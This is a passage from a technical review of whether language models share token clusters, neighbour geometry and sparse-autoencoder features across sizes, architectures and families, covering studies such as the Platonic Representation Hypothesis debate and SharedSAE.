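The researchers then kept these clusters fixed and rebuilt the graph for each of five larger models, using that model's vectors for the same predictions. The clusters' conductance was well below 1 in every model, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, while random sets had a conductance of about 1. Predictions that are close together in the smallest model therefore tend to be close together in the larger ones.

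However, random sets are an easy baseline to beat. In a random set of 976 predictions out of 780,000, only about one in 800 links would stay inside the set, so its conductance has to be near 1. A set of predictions that all end in a comma might have much lower conductance simply because they share a token. Many of the clusters are nearly this uniform. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster is 1.23, roughly that of an even mix of two to four tokens. Random sets with the same tokens as the clusters would be a stricter baseline.

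When Gordon and colleagues clustered each larger model separately, they found fewer clusters:

| Parameters in the model | Clusters | Parts measured |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 |

Most of the patterns in the larger models' clusters had already appeared among the original 510. Gordon and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower counts: weights are harder to sample in a larger model, distances are noisier when vectors have more dimensions, and larger models may respond to so many patterns that the clusters blur together.

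The method alone can also change the cluster count a great deal. Replacing the noisy training steps with plain random noise produced only 288 clusters in Pythia-14M and removed the separation between opening and closing quotation marks. The lower counts in larger models are therefore poor evidence that those models have lost clusters.

### How patterns in text could produce shared clusters

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by modes, which are patterns in how contexts and next tokens go together. The probability of each combination in real text can be arranged in a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks this table into modes, each of which pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across next tokens.

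In a simplified version of their example, there are three contexts that end in a full stop. The first always leads to a capitalised word, the second always leads to a new line, and the third leads to either with equal probability. With capitalised words in the top row and new lines in the bottom row, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The first mode gives equal weight to all three contexts and to both continuations, so it describes what the contexts have in common. The second mode contrasts the continuations, with weights of 1 for capitalised words and −1 for new lines. Its weights for the three contexts are 1, −1 and 0 (before rescaling), so the ambiguous context does not contribute to it.

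Gordon and colleagues show that the vector of susceptibilities for a prediction is a weighted sum over pairs of modes:

$$\chi_{xy}=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

The number $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$, which depends only on the text, measures how strongly the context pattern of mode $\alpha$ and the next-token pattern of mode $\beta$ account for $y$ following $x$. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that centres the vectors. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, they have similar values of $s$, so their vectors are close together in any model that has learned from the text. A model separates them only if it responds to a mode that distinguishes them.

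Unlike the particle theory of attention, this gives a reason why models with different weights would have the same clusters. If two models respond to the same modes, the same text should produce similar groups in both. If one model doesn't respond to the contrast in the example, it could merge a group of capitalised words with a group of new lines, while the other model keeps the two groups separate.

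The formula is exact for susceptibilities, but it doesn't apply to token representations, which are not sums of this kind. The last layers should arguably behave similarly, because contexts with the same next-token probabilities must be equivalent inputs to the step that computes those probabilities. That argument is much weaker for middle layers, where the model may keep information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

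The explanation is also hard to test on real text. Finding the modes would require the probability of every next token in every context, which nobody knows. Gordon and colleagues instead observe clusters and take them as signs of strong modes. Larger models also had fewer clusters, though one might expect them to have more because they respond to more modes. Noisy measurement could explain this, but the experiments don't confirm that it does.

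### Models trained on different text

All six Pythia models have the same tokenizer and training text, so comparing them can't show how much the clusters depend on the text. Gordon and colleagues list the use of one model family and one collection of texts among their limitations. Their explanation implies that models trained on different texts should share clusters for patterns that both texts contain, and differ on patterns that only one contains.

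Any two models of English should have clusters for common uses of prepositions. But Pythia-14M was trained on the Pile, which includes computer-generated mathematics problems and emails from the energy company Enron. One of the model's clusters contains "True" and "False" as answers to such problems, and another contains the commas in lists of email addresses. A model trained on no similar text should lack both clusters.

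Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, varied the amount of training text instead of the kind. They trained one six-layer BERT on all of Wikipedia, about six million paragraphs, and another on 90,000 random paragraphs. They built clusters from the models' mistakes, not from vectors. After hiding or altering one token at a time, they linked two tokens if the model guessed each in place of the other at least 5% as often as it guessed the correct token, then joined all the linked tokens into clusters.

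Both models had a cluster of the 12 months and several small clusters of related words, such as directions. In the model trained on all of Wikipedia, but not the one trained on less of it, the months cluster also included "can", because "may" is both a month and a verb. Tzach and colleagues judged the clusters highly similar by looking at them and did not measure how many tokens they shared. The result suggests that a small sample of text can be enough for some clusters to form, but both models were trained on text from Wikipedia.

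The training texts differ much more in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025), which compares three BERT models trained separately on English, Chinese and French. The average correlation between the models' representations, across the test words and all layers, was 0.115. By this measure, the models have a little in common even without a shared language, but the comparison doesn't involve clusters.

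Specht and colleagues also clustered English and Mandarin text together within each model and checked whether sentences and their translations activated the same clusters. This happened most in Qwen, less in Llama and not at all in GPT-2, which they included as an English-only contrast. That fits the idea that clusters depend on patterns in the training text. Different training data could also explain the weak agreement between Qwen and Llama, but so could their different tokenizers.

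## How similar is the wider geometry of representations across models?

Clusters are one part of the geometry of token representations, and researchers have compared this geometry across models far more often than they have compared clusters. Language models from different companies share many nearest neighbours. But almost all of the evidence concerns whole texts or vocabulary embeddings, and two models can have the same neighbours but different clusters.

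### Neighbours of whole texts

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, from five developers including Google and Meta. They ran the same 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through every model. At each layer, they took the vector of each text's last token and found the 10 other texts with the closest vectors by cosine distance. They then compared every layer of one model with every layer of another using the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the average share of these neighbours that the two layers have in common.

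For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of their 10 neighbours, compared with an average of 0.05 expected by chance. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared 6. None of the Llama model's neighbours at layer 10 were still neighbours at layer 30. The neighbours therefore changed with depth in much the same way in both models.

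This pattern recurred across the 24 models. Scores were highest between layers at similar relative depths, and they were about as high in the middle layers as in the first and last. To test the pattern, Wolfram and Schein took models with $n$ and $m$ layers, where $n\ge m$, and counted layer $i$ of the deeper model and layer $j$ of the other as corresponding if

$$j\le i\le j+n-m$$

Corresponding layers had a higher average score than non-corresponding layers in every pair of models. Scores for neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the test compared each result with 100,000 scrambled tables of scores that kept 5-by-5 blocks of layers intact. The largest $p$-value for any pair was 0.005.

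The rule is loose when two models differ greatly in depth. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32, so each Mistral layer counts as corresponding to 49 Llama layers. The best-matching layers are more informative. In every pair, they stayed close to equal relative depth, although many middle layers of a large model could match just a few in a small one. This is better evidence of shared timing than the LessWrong project's effective ranks because it covers several families. It still concerns the arrangement of texts, and doesn't show when clusters form or merge.

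Some of the agreement may arise because each vector belongs to a text's last token, so a similar ending could be enough to make two texts neighbours. Many of the shared neighbours in the first ice-climbing comparison ended with a request to follow someone on Twitter. When Wolfram and Schein used strings of 100 random characters instead, strings whose last few characters matched were usually neighbours in early and late layers.

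Endings can't fully explain the depth pattern, because a weak version of it remained when one model processed English passages from books and the other processed German translations, although agreement was lower. Attention can't fully explain it either, since the pattern also held for Falcon Mamba, a model without attention layers.

### Neighbours in the vocabulary

In the theory of attention, the starting arrangement of tokens helps determine which of them cluster together. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared these arrangements between models within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, but not across families.

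They first took the same 20,000 tokens from each model, computed the cosine similarity of every pair, and correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were high among the GPT-2 models but low among the Gemma 2 models. Three of the larger Llama 3 models have separate tables of vectors for input tokens and for computing next-token probabilities (the unembeddings). Correlations were high for the unembeddings but low for the input embeddings. If these models turned out to share clusters in their early layers, similar input embeddings would therefore be a poor explanation, except for clusters of copies of the same token.

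Lee and colleagues also compared neighbourhoods. They wrote each embedding $e_i$ as a weighted sum of its 10 nearest neighbours, choosing the weights to minimise

$$\Big\|e_i-\sum_{j}W_{ij}e_j\Big\|^2,\qquad \sum_j W_{ij}=1$$

They then measured the cosine similarity between a token's weights in two models, which is 0 if the models share none of the token's neighbours. Most tokens scored high in all three families, including Gemma 2. So two vocabularies can have similar neighbourhoods even when their overall arrangements differ. Some tokens scored 0, possibly because they hardly occurred in the training data and kept roughly the random embeddings they started with.

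The study's evidence about groups comes from intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the embeddings around a token occupy. Lee and colleagues took a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components, or main directions of variation, that they needed to account for 95% of the variance. These are some of the results for GPT-2 medium:

| Token | Intrinsic dimension | Some nearest neighbours |
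|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54, 55 |
| police | 577 | cops, Officers, NYPD |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| Random vectors | 605 ± 7.3 | no clear pattern |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, zipper |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip |

Lee and colleagues conclude that tokens with a low intrinsic dimension form more coherent groups. But the intrinsic dimension of "Nissan" is within the range for random vectors, even though its closest neighbours are all car makers. One reason may be that the measure uses 1,200 neighbours, far more than the number of car brands in the vocabulary, so it can miss a small cluster around a token.

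Intrinsic dimensions for 500 tokens correlated well between models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but poorly within Gemma 2. *Universality of intrinsic dimension of latent representations across models* reports a similar match between three image models, where the dimension varied by type of picture but not by network. A token can have the same dimension in two models but different neighbours. For example, "Nissan" could have a dimension of 599 in both but be near car makers in one and Japanese cities in the other. Lee and colleagues judged by eye whether their groups were coherent and didn't check whether other models had the same groups.

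They tested whether the shared geometry has a practical use by fitting a linear map between two models' unembeddings and using it to transfer steering vectors. Vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models usually changed the 8-billion-parameter model's answers in much the same way as its own steering vectors did. This suggests that models in the same family share directions, but it isn't evidence that tokens form separate groups, because the method would work equally well if they didn't.

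### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The broadest claim about shared geometry is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. They suggest that images and texts are different views of the same world, much as Plato held that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms. They also suggest that as models improve, they will converge on a common representation of that world, whatever kind of data they learn from.

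Their main experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They found each image's 10 nearest neighbours in a vision model and each caption's 10 nearest neighbours in a language model, then measured the overlap. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision model.

Token clusters would converge if every aspect of the geometry did. But the experiment represents each caption by the average of its token vectors, and two models could have similar averages while arranging the individual tokens differently.

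The raw CKA scores also overstated the trend. Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models and recalibrated each score against shuffled pairs of images and captions. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The researchers propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

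Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this is too strong. They kept the 1,024 original pairs but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections:

| Collection searched | Score for 1 neighbour | Score for 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 image–caption pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

In a small collection, two models may agree on a neighbour only because the collection contains nothing closer. With millions of items, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. The score stayed stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of its size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues reply to Gröger and colleagues that the "local" agreement was agreement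 on broad categories.

They also tested 55 language models and found that the newest ones no longer followed the original trend when ability was measured with reasoning tests. The trend partly continued on two of the original types of test, which are closer to plain text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) is more favourable to the hypothesis, reporting that the trend persists for newer language models if the captions are informative enough. But it agrees that a vision model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

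How a model is trained may matter as much as its size for how closely its representations match those of other models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies training on pairs of related inputs instead of next-token prediction. It proves that separate models trained this way on images and on text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data describe the same states of the world. In its experiments, a text model trained this way with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 for similarity to a vision model, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times larger, scored 0.154. Rotation preserves every cluster, so models that meet the theorem's conditions would share clusters, but the theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models.

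For token clusters, the comparisons between language models are more relevant than the dispute over vision. Koepke and colleagues found that two OpenLLaMA models, with 3 and 13 billion parameters, agreed on the single nearest neighbour of 59–62% of captions, and this share barely changed as the collection grew to a million. They also compared six language models from different families on long descriptions of pictures. Within each category of picture, the models ranked the distances between descriptions almost identically, with correlations of 0.94–0.98. Agreement depended on the quality of the text. On the short original Wikipedia captions, the correlation for one pair of models from different families was only 0.75.

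### Why the same neighbours can give different clusters

If a clustering method uses only the links in a neighbour graph, two models with identical graphs must have identical clusters. HDBSCAN also uses distances, so two models can have identical lists of neighbours but different clusters. For example, "walk", "jump" and "talk" form nine tokens when each takes "-s", "-ed" or no ending. Suppose that in model A, forms of the same verb are 1 unit apart, verbs with the same ending are 2 units apart, and all other pairs are about 2.2 units apart. In model B, forms of the same verb are 2 units apart and verbs with the same ending are 1 unit apart.

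The four nearest neighbours of "walked" are then "walk", "walks", "jumped" and "talked" in both models. Every other token also has the same four neighbours in both models, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1. But model A clusters the tokens by verb and model B by ending, so no two tokens share a cluster in both. The score misses this because it uses four neighbours, while each token shares its cluster with only two others. With two neighbours, the score would be 0. In-text clusters average four or five tokens, so a score based on 10 neighbours could miss a similar disagreement.

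You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, use a measure that is closer to clustering. Starting with separate items, they add links from shortest to longest and keep a link only if it joins two groups that aren't yet connected. This produces a minimum spanning tree, which connects $n$ items with $n-1$ links. For trees $T_A$ and $T_B$ from two models, the overlap is

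$$\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{n-1}$$

After recalibration, the overlap between vision and language models still tended to rise with the models' ability. Because the tree spans the whole collection, You et al. take this as evidence against the view of Gröger et al. that only local neighbourhoods converge. Both groups found much weaker agreement on distances.

HDBSCAN forms clusters by cutting long links in a tree of this kind, built from its adjusted distances. The clusters depend on which links are long as well as which tokens are linked, so two models can share every link but no clusters. Suppose eight tokens lie along a line in the same order in both models. Each tree links every token to the next, so the overlap is 1. If model A has wide gaps after the second, fourth and sixth tokens, cutting the long links leaves the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8. If model B has wide gaps after the first, third,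 fifth and seventh tokens, cutting them leaves the pairs 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, with tokens 1 and 8 alone.

Agreement on distances therefore matters, but it doesn't have to be exact. You and colleagues multiply the contribution of each shared link by a weight:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_A-\log \tilde d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde d_A$ and $\tilde d_B$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. At $\tau=0.01$, a 1% difference in length cuts the weight to 0.37. At the strictest setting, $\tau=0.0001$, a 0.1% difference cuts it almost to zero. Two models could fail these tests and still have the same clusters, as long as their wide gaps were in the same places.

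### Which scores are high enough?

When tokens have mostly the same neighbours in two models, the effect on clusters depends on which neighbours differ. Suppose model A has 80 clusters of five tokens, and each token links to the other four in its cluster, for a total of 1,600 links. In model B, one token in each of 79 clusters has one of its four links replaced by a link to the next cluster. The neighbour score is 0.95, but a method that treats all connected tokens as one cluster would find a single cluster of 400 tokens in model B, and the ARI between the models would be 0. HDBSCAN is less sensitive to stray links because it takes density into account, but a few tokens in the gap between two groups can still join them.

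Conductance is more stable, and a neighbour score does put a limit on it. Let $m$ be the score for the tokens in model A's clusters. On average, at least a share $m$ of these tokens' links in model B go to neighbours they also have in model A. The only shared neighbours outside a token's cluster are ones that were already outside it in model A. Averaged over the tokens, the conductance of model A's clusters therefore satisfies

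$$\mathrm{Cond}_B\le \mathrm{Cond}_A+1-m$$

If the score is 0.6 and clusters have a conductance of 0.1 in model A, their conductance in model B can be at most 0.5, whereas small random groups would have a conductance close to 1. Scores like those of the two OpenLLaMA models therefore imply that some group structure carries over, if the items form groups at all. The same would be true across model families if the 6 or 7 shared neighbours in the ice-climbing example were typical. For a score of 0.135, as between images and captions, the limit is 0.965, so almost any result is possible. In-text clusters are so small that both measures would again have to use about four neighbours per token.

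The correlations of 0.94–0.98 between language models are compatible with completely different small clusters, even though the order of the distances determines how HDBSCAN splits groups (but not which groups it finally keeps). A correlation over all pairs hardly depends on small clusters. In the earlier example of a 450-token prompt with 50 clusters, only about 0.4% of token pairs share a cluster. If two models ranked all the distances identically and we then swapped each of these close pairs with a random pair in one model's ranking, the rank correlation would fall only from 1 to about 0.98.

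All of these scores also come from captions or articles, and neighbours may be easier or harder to match among the tokens of a single prompt. Two models could agree on a token's neighbours because a prompt contains few alternatives, as with the 1,024 captions. Clusters drawn from a whole corpus would be a harder test, because each token has many more possible neighbours.

The closest evidence about individual tokens comes from a shared SAE dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained on four models from different families. They used the dictionary to encode a token's vector from one model and reconstruct the matching vector in another. These reconstructions explained 73–79% of the variance in the other model, compared with 78–83% for SAEs trained on each model separately. A token's representation in one model therefore contains much of the information needed to predict its representation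 in another.

However, the training rewarded this kind of reconstruction, and the learned maps between models can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes which representations are closest to each other. The missing variance could also contain the gaps between clusters. In the earlier example where CKA was 0.99, the horizontal coordinate accounts for 92% of the variance but separates only the copies of "the" from everything else. A reconstruction that kept only this coordinate would merge the other two clusters.

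Shared neighbours across model families are compatible with Specht and colleagues' finding that clusters in Qwen and Llama match only weakly. The studies used different items, and even on the same items, two models could share most neighbours and still divide the tokens into different clusters.

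## How universal are sparse-autoencoder features?

Two models share an SAE feature if each has a dictionary entry that is active on much the same tokens. Small models trained on the same text share many features, while features from different companies' models match much less closely. Some of the mismatch comes from the SAEs rather than the models, because even two SAEs trained on the same model learn somewhat different features.

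### From neurons to features

Before SAEs became common, researchers looked for shared neurons, the individual units inside feed-forward layers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and recorded every neuron's activation, which is the strength of its response to each token. The correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

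$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $v_i$ is neuron $i$'s activation on a token, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations. For each neuron in the first copy, the researchers found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.

The best match among nearly 100,000 candidates will look fairly good regardless of what the models have in common. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and subtracted the resulting score from the original. The difference exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of the first copy's 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. They say there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal, but the neurons above 0.5 usually had clear roles, such as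 responding to a particular letter or to medical text.

The models may have more than 1% of their structure in common. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and two models may distribute the same concepts among their neurons differently. Suppose a neuron in model A responds to one concept, while a neuron in model B adds up 100 independent concepts in equal amounts, including that one. The correlation between the two neurons is only $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, although both models represent the concept. SAEs are meant to undo this mixing.

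In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.) applied the correlation test to SAE features from two one-layer models. Lan and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs can find features that respond to the same concepts in different models. Later studies use a similar procedure, called post-hoc matching. Researchers train a separate SAE on each model, run the same text through both models, and pair each feature with the feature in the other SAE whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.

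### Comparing a transformer with Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, matched features between Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers and instead carries information forward in a running state. The two models have the same tokenizer, training text and vector size (768 numbers), but Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. They trained a separate SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. They then used a million tokens of web text to find each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any feature from any layer of Mamba.

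They also repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model:

| Compared with the original Pythia SAEs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a retrained Pythia model | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The largest drop in average correlation, from 1 to 0.81, occurs without any change in the model. Retraining Pythia lowers the average by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by 0.02 more. These drops don't measure the effect of each cause exactly, but SAE training seems to account for more of the disagreement than differences between the models do. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched almost equally well in Mamba and in the retrained Pythia model.

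The best match for a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia was usually near layer $2l$ of Mamba, which is the same relative depth. Wolfram and Schein found the same pattern in the neighbours of whole texts.

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues compared the two models' neurons and found almost no similarity. SAE features can easily beat this baseline because many of them do little more than detect one token. More than 30% of the Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95, and the researchers found on inspection that pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Both models receive that token as input, so the match is weak evidence of what they have learned.

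More complex features, such as those that respond to a theme, usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two features can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear interpretation. The average of 0.74 therefore includes both near-perfect matches between simple features and looser matches between complex ones.

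Wang and colleagues also looked for an algorithm that Mamba shares with transformers. When a token reappears in a text, language models often predict the token that followed it earlier. The researchers replaced activations along particular paths through Mamba to find which paths this prediction depends on. Like a transformer, Mamba combines information about neighbouring tokens and retrieves it when the first token reappears, but it stores the information one position later. Matching features by their activations could not have provided this evidence of shared function, which covers one algorithm.

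### When two SAEs disagree about one model

Ognev and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, for the claim that SAEs trained from different seeds disagree on most features. The average best-match correlation of 0.81 in Wang and colleagues' experiment may still be compatible with this claim, because a high average can include many poor matches. If 70% of features had a correlation of 0.98 with their best match and the rest had 0.4, the average would be 0.81. Several features can also share the same best match, which a one-to-one pairing would not allow.

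Disagreement also varies between experiments. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, Lan and colleagues found that every feature from one SAE had its own partner in a second SAE, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between paired directions. Their SAEs for larger models were much less consistent.

One reason for such disagreement is that several dictionaries can describe the same representations about equally well. Earlier work cited by Lan and colleagues found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Suppose an SAE covers such a circle with four features, for December–February, March–May, June–August and September–November. Another SAE trained on the same model might divide the same circle in different places, into January–March, April–June, July–September and October–December. If all months are equally common and each feature is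 simply on or off, each feature's correlation with its closest match in the other SAE is 0.56.

One SAE can also split a concept into more features than another. Ognev and colleagues found two features for the word "United" in one of their dictionaries, where another SAE might have only one.

Ognev and colleagues compared SAEs from four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The median best correlation between SAEs trained on different models was 0.45, ranging from 0.40 to 0.51 for individual pairs of models. This was well below the 0.77 for two SAEs trained on Qwen3.

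Changing the model matters much more here than it did for Pythia and Mamba. One possible reason is that the four models have different tokenizers and training data, whereas Pythia and Mamba share both. Differences in method may also contribute. Wang and colleagues searched every layer of Mamba, which gave each Pythia feature about 590,000 possible partners, while Ognev and colleagues compared one layer per model, with 32,768 possible partners. The studies also use different kinds of SAE, and one reports means while the other reports medians. Even so, the close match between Pythia and Mamba is poor evidence that features from different companies' models would match as closely.

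### When one SAE changes its description

Bolik and colleagues examine a different kind of instability, which involves only one SAE and one model. If the features active on "shovel" are a list of the object's properties, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should add features for the colour and keep the existing ones. For a noun $t_0$ and the same noun with $k$ adjectives, $t_k$, they measure the share of the noun's features that disappear:

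$$R_k=\frac{|F(t_0)\setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}$$

Here $F(t)$ is the set of features active on the noun itself. If "shovel" had 50 active features and 35 of them remained active in "yellow shovel", $R_1$ would be 0.3.

In synthetic data built from known features, wide enough SAEs mostly kept the existing features active when a new one was added to the input. Bolik and colleagues then built 200 phrases from real words, with up to five adjectives each, and found that adjectives changed the active features much more than human judgements of the change in meaning would suggest. Some change is unavoidable in SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features per token, because an old feature must turn off whenever a new one turns on.

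The result makes the set of active features a questionable description of a token, even within a single model. This isn't necessarily a fault in the SAE, since attention changes the noun's representation when an adjective precedes it. The result also isn't evidence that different models have different features.

### Similar spaces without matching features

Lan and colleagues proposed that different SAE features may still be arranged similarly. To test this, they paired features by how strongly their activations correlated, then compared the paired features' directions using two measures.

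Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of variation in each SAE's features, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two SAEs, and averages those correlations. The score can be 1 even if one arrangement is a stretched version of the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is more sensitive to distances. It lists the distance between every two features in one SAE, does the same for their partners in the other, and computes the rank correlation between the lists. Neither score changes if all the directions in one model rotate together.

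Here are two of the results, with the average score for randomly paired features in brackets:

| Models and layers | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 of each | 0.84 (0.008) | 0.25 (0.0004) |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11, and Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 0.70 (0.009) | 0.195 (0.0004) |

Similarity was usually highest between middle layers, and the first layer never had a significant score. SVCCA scores were much higher than RSA scores, so the paired features seem to span related spaces, but the distances between features don't seem to be similar across models.

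These scores apply only to features that passed several filters. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs whose two features had at least one word in common among their five most strongly activating tokens. They also removed features that shared a partner. The filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs. Between Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B, the filters kept 7%, and the SVCCA score was 0.3.

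Random pairs are also an easy baseline, because they needn't have a word in common. A stricter test shuffled pairs only within a category of meaning. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83 with the original pairs and 0.15 with shuffled ones, so the general topic can't explain the similarity. In a similar test of two Gemma models, the result for features about countries did not differ significantly from that for shuffled pairs. But the original pairs still have words in common. If both models place a feature for "rage" close to their representation of that word, the features may just inherit the arrangement of the words.

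Two SAEs can have similar feature spaces without having matched features, or the reverse. In the months example, each SAE has four directions evenly spaced around a circle, and rotating one set by 30 degrees aligns it with the other. SVCCA and RSA are both 1, even though no feature has a correlation above 0.56 with its partner.

Conversely, suppose two models have features for winter, spring, summer and autumn, and each feature is active on exactly the same tokens in both. Model A arranges them around a circle in that order, while model B arranges them as winter, summer, spring, autumn. Each matched pair of features has a correlation of 1, but the RSA score is −0.5 because seasons that are opposite each other in one model are neighbours in the other.

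In real SAEs, features from different models can have activations that match fairly well but arrangements that don't. Lan and colleagues report that feature pairs with a mean activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. A researcher needs matching activations to reuse a feature's label in another model, but needs matching arrangements to move a whole set of steering vectors with a single transformation.

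Comparisons of feature spaces also need a ceiling, which can be estimated by comparing SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs this way on Pythia-70M, SVCCA averaged only 0.376 between SAEs on the same layer. For the model trained on children's stories, it was 0.94 after filtering. The Pythia SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for the public SAEs in their main Pythia comparison. A score of 0.3 between two models could therefore be close to the ceiling for one kind of SAE and far below it for another.

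### SAEs on untrained models

Lan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Heap et al. in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers produced features about as interpretable as those from trained ones. Most of these features respond to something simple, such as a single token. SAEs trained on two different transformers could therefore have matching, interpretable features because of patterns in the text, even if neither transformer had learned anything.

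To test this explanation, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from Pythia-70M with SAEs from a copy that had random weights everywhere except the embeddings. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of the feature pairs passed the filters. This suggests that the trained model's features are not just what any transformer would produce from the same text.

However, the experiment compares a trained model with an untrained one. Two untrained models might still match each other well through their simple token features. The small share of surviving pairs is also less striking because only about 2–4% survived between two trained models when the SAEs had the same amount of training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* adds some evidence that training the model matters, since SAE features from a random GPT-2 did not recur when the SAE was retrained.

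### Training one dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one dictionary for several models. A crosscoder takes several models' vectors as input together and reconstructs all of them from one set of feature activations. Researchers mainly use crosscoders to find differences between a model and its fine-tuned version. A universal SAE encodes the vectors of only one model, chosen at random for each batch of training data, and reconstructs every model's vectors from the resulting feature activations.

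Ognev and colleagues' method, SharedSAE, gives each model its own encoder and decoder but uses the same 32,768 feature numbers for all of them. Feature 8319, for instance, has a different direction in each model, but training encourages it to be active on the same text. In all four models, it activates most strongly on the word "free".

For each token, encoder $m$ produces a list $a_m$ with a strength for every feature. The method adds up the lists and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals:

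$$I=\operatorname{Top}_{128}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4}\frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

Each list is divided by its length because the models' vectors differ greatly in size. In an early test without this step, Gemma-3 contributed 93% of the total. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model's encoder makes the selection alone, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

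Training reduces the error in reconstructing each model's vector, both from its own feature strengths and from another model's strengths, after adjusting for scale. The researchers trained the dictionary on 3.9 million aligned token positions from English web pages, using vectors from about 85% of the way through each model.

They then compared the results with separate SAEs and with their own implementation of a universal SAE. In these tests, each model's encoder selects its features without the others:

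| | Separate SAEs | SharedSAE | Universal SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance explained | 83.1% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| Prediction ability kept (1 = all) | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.925 |
| Median correlation of a feature between models | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Median overlap of a feature's 50 strongest positions in two models | 13.5 | 31.5 | 28 |

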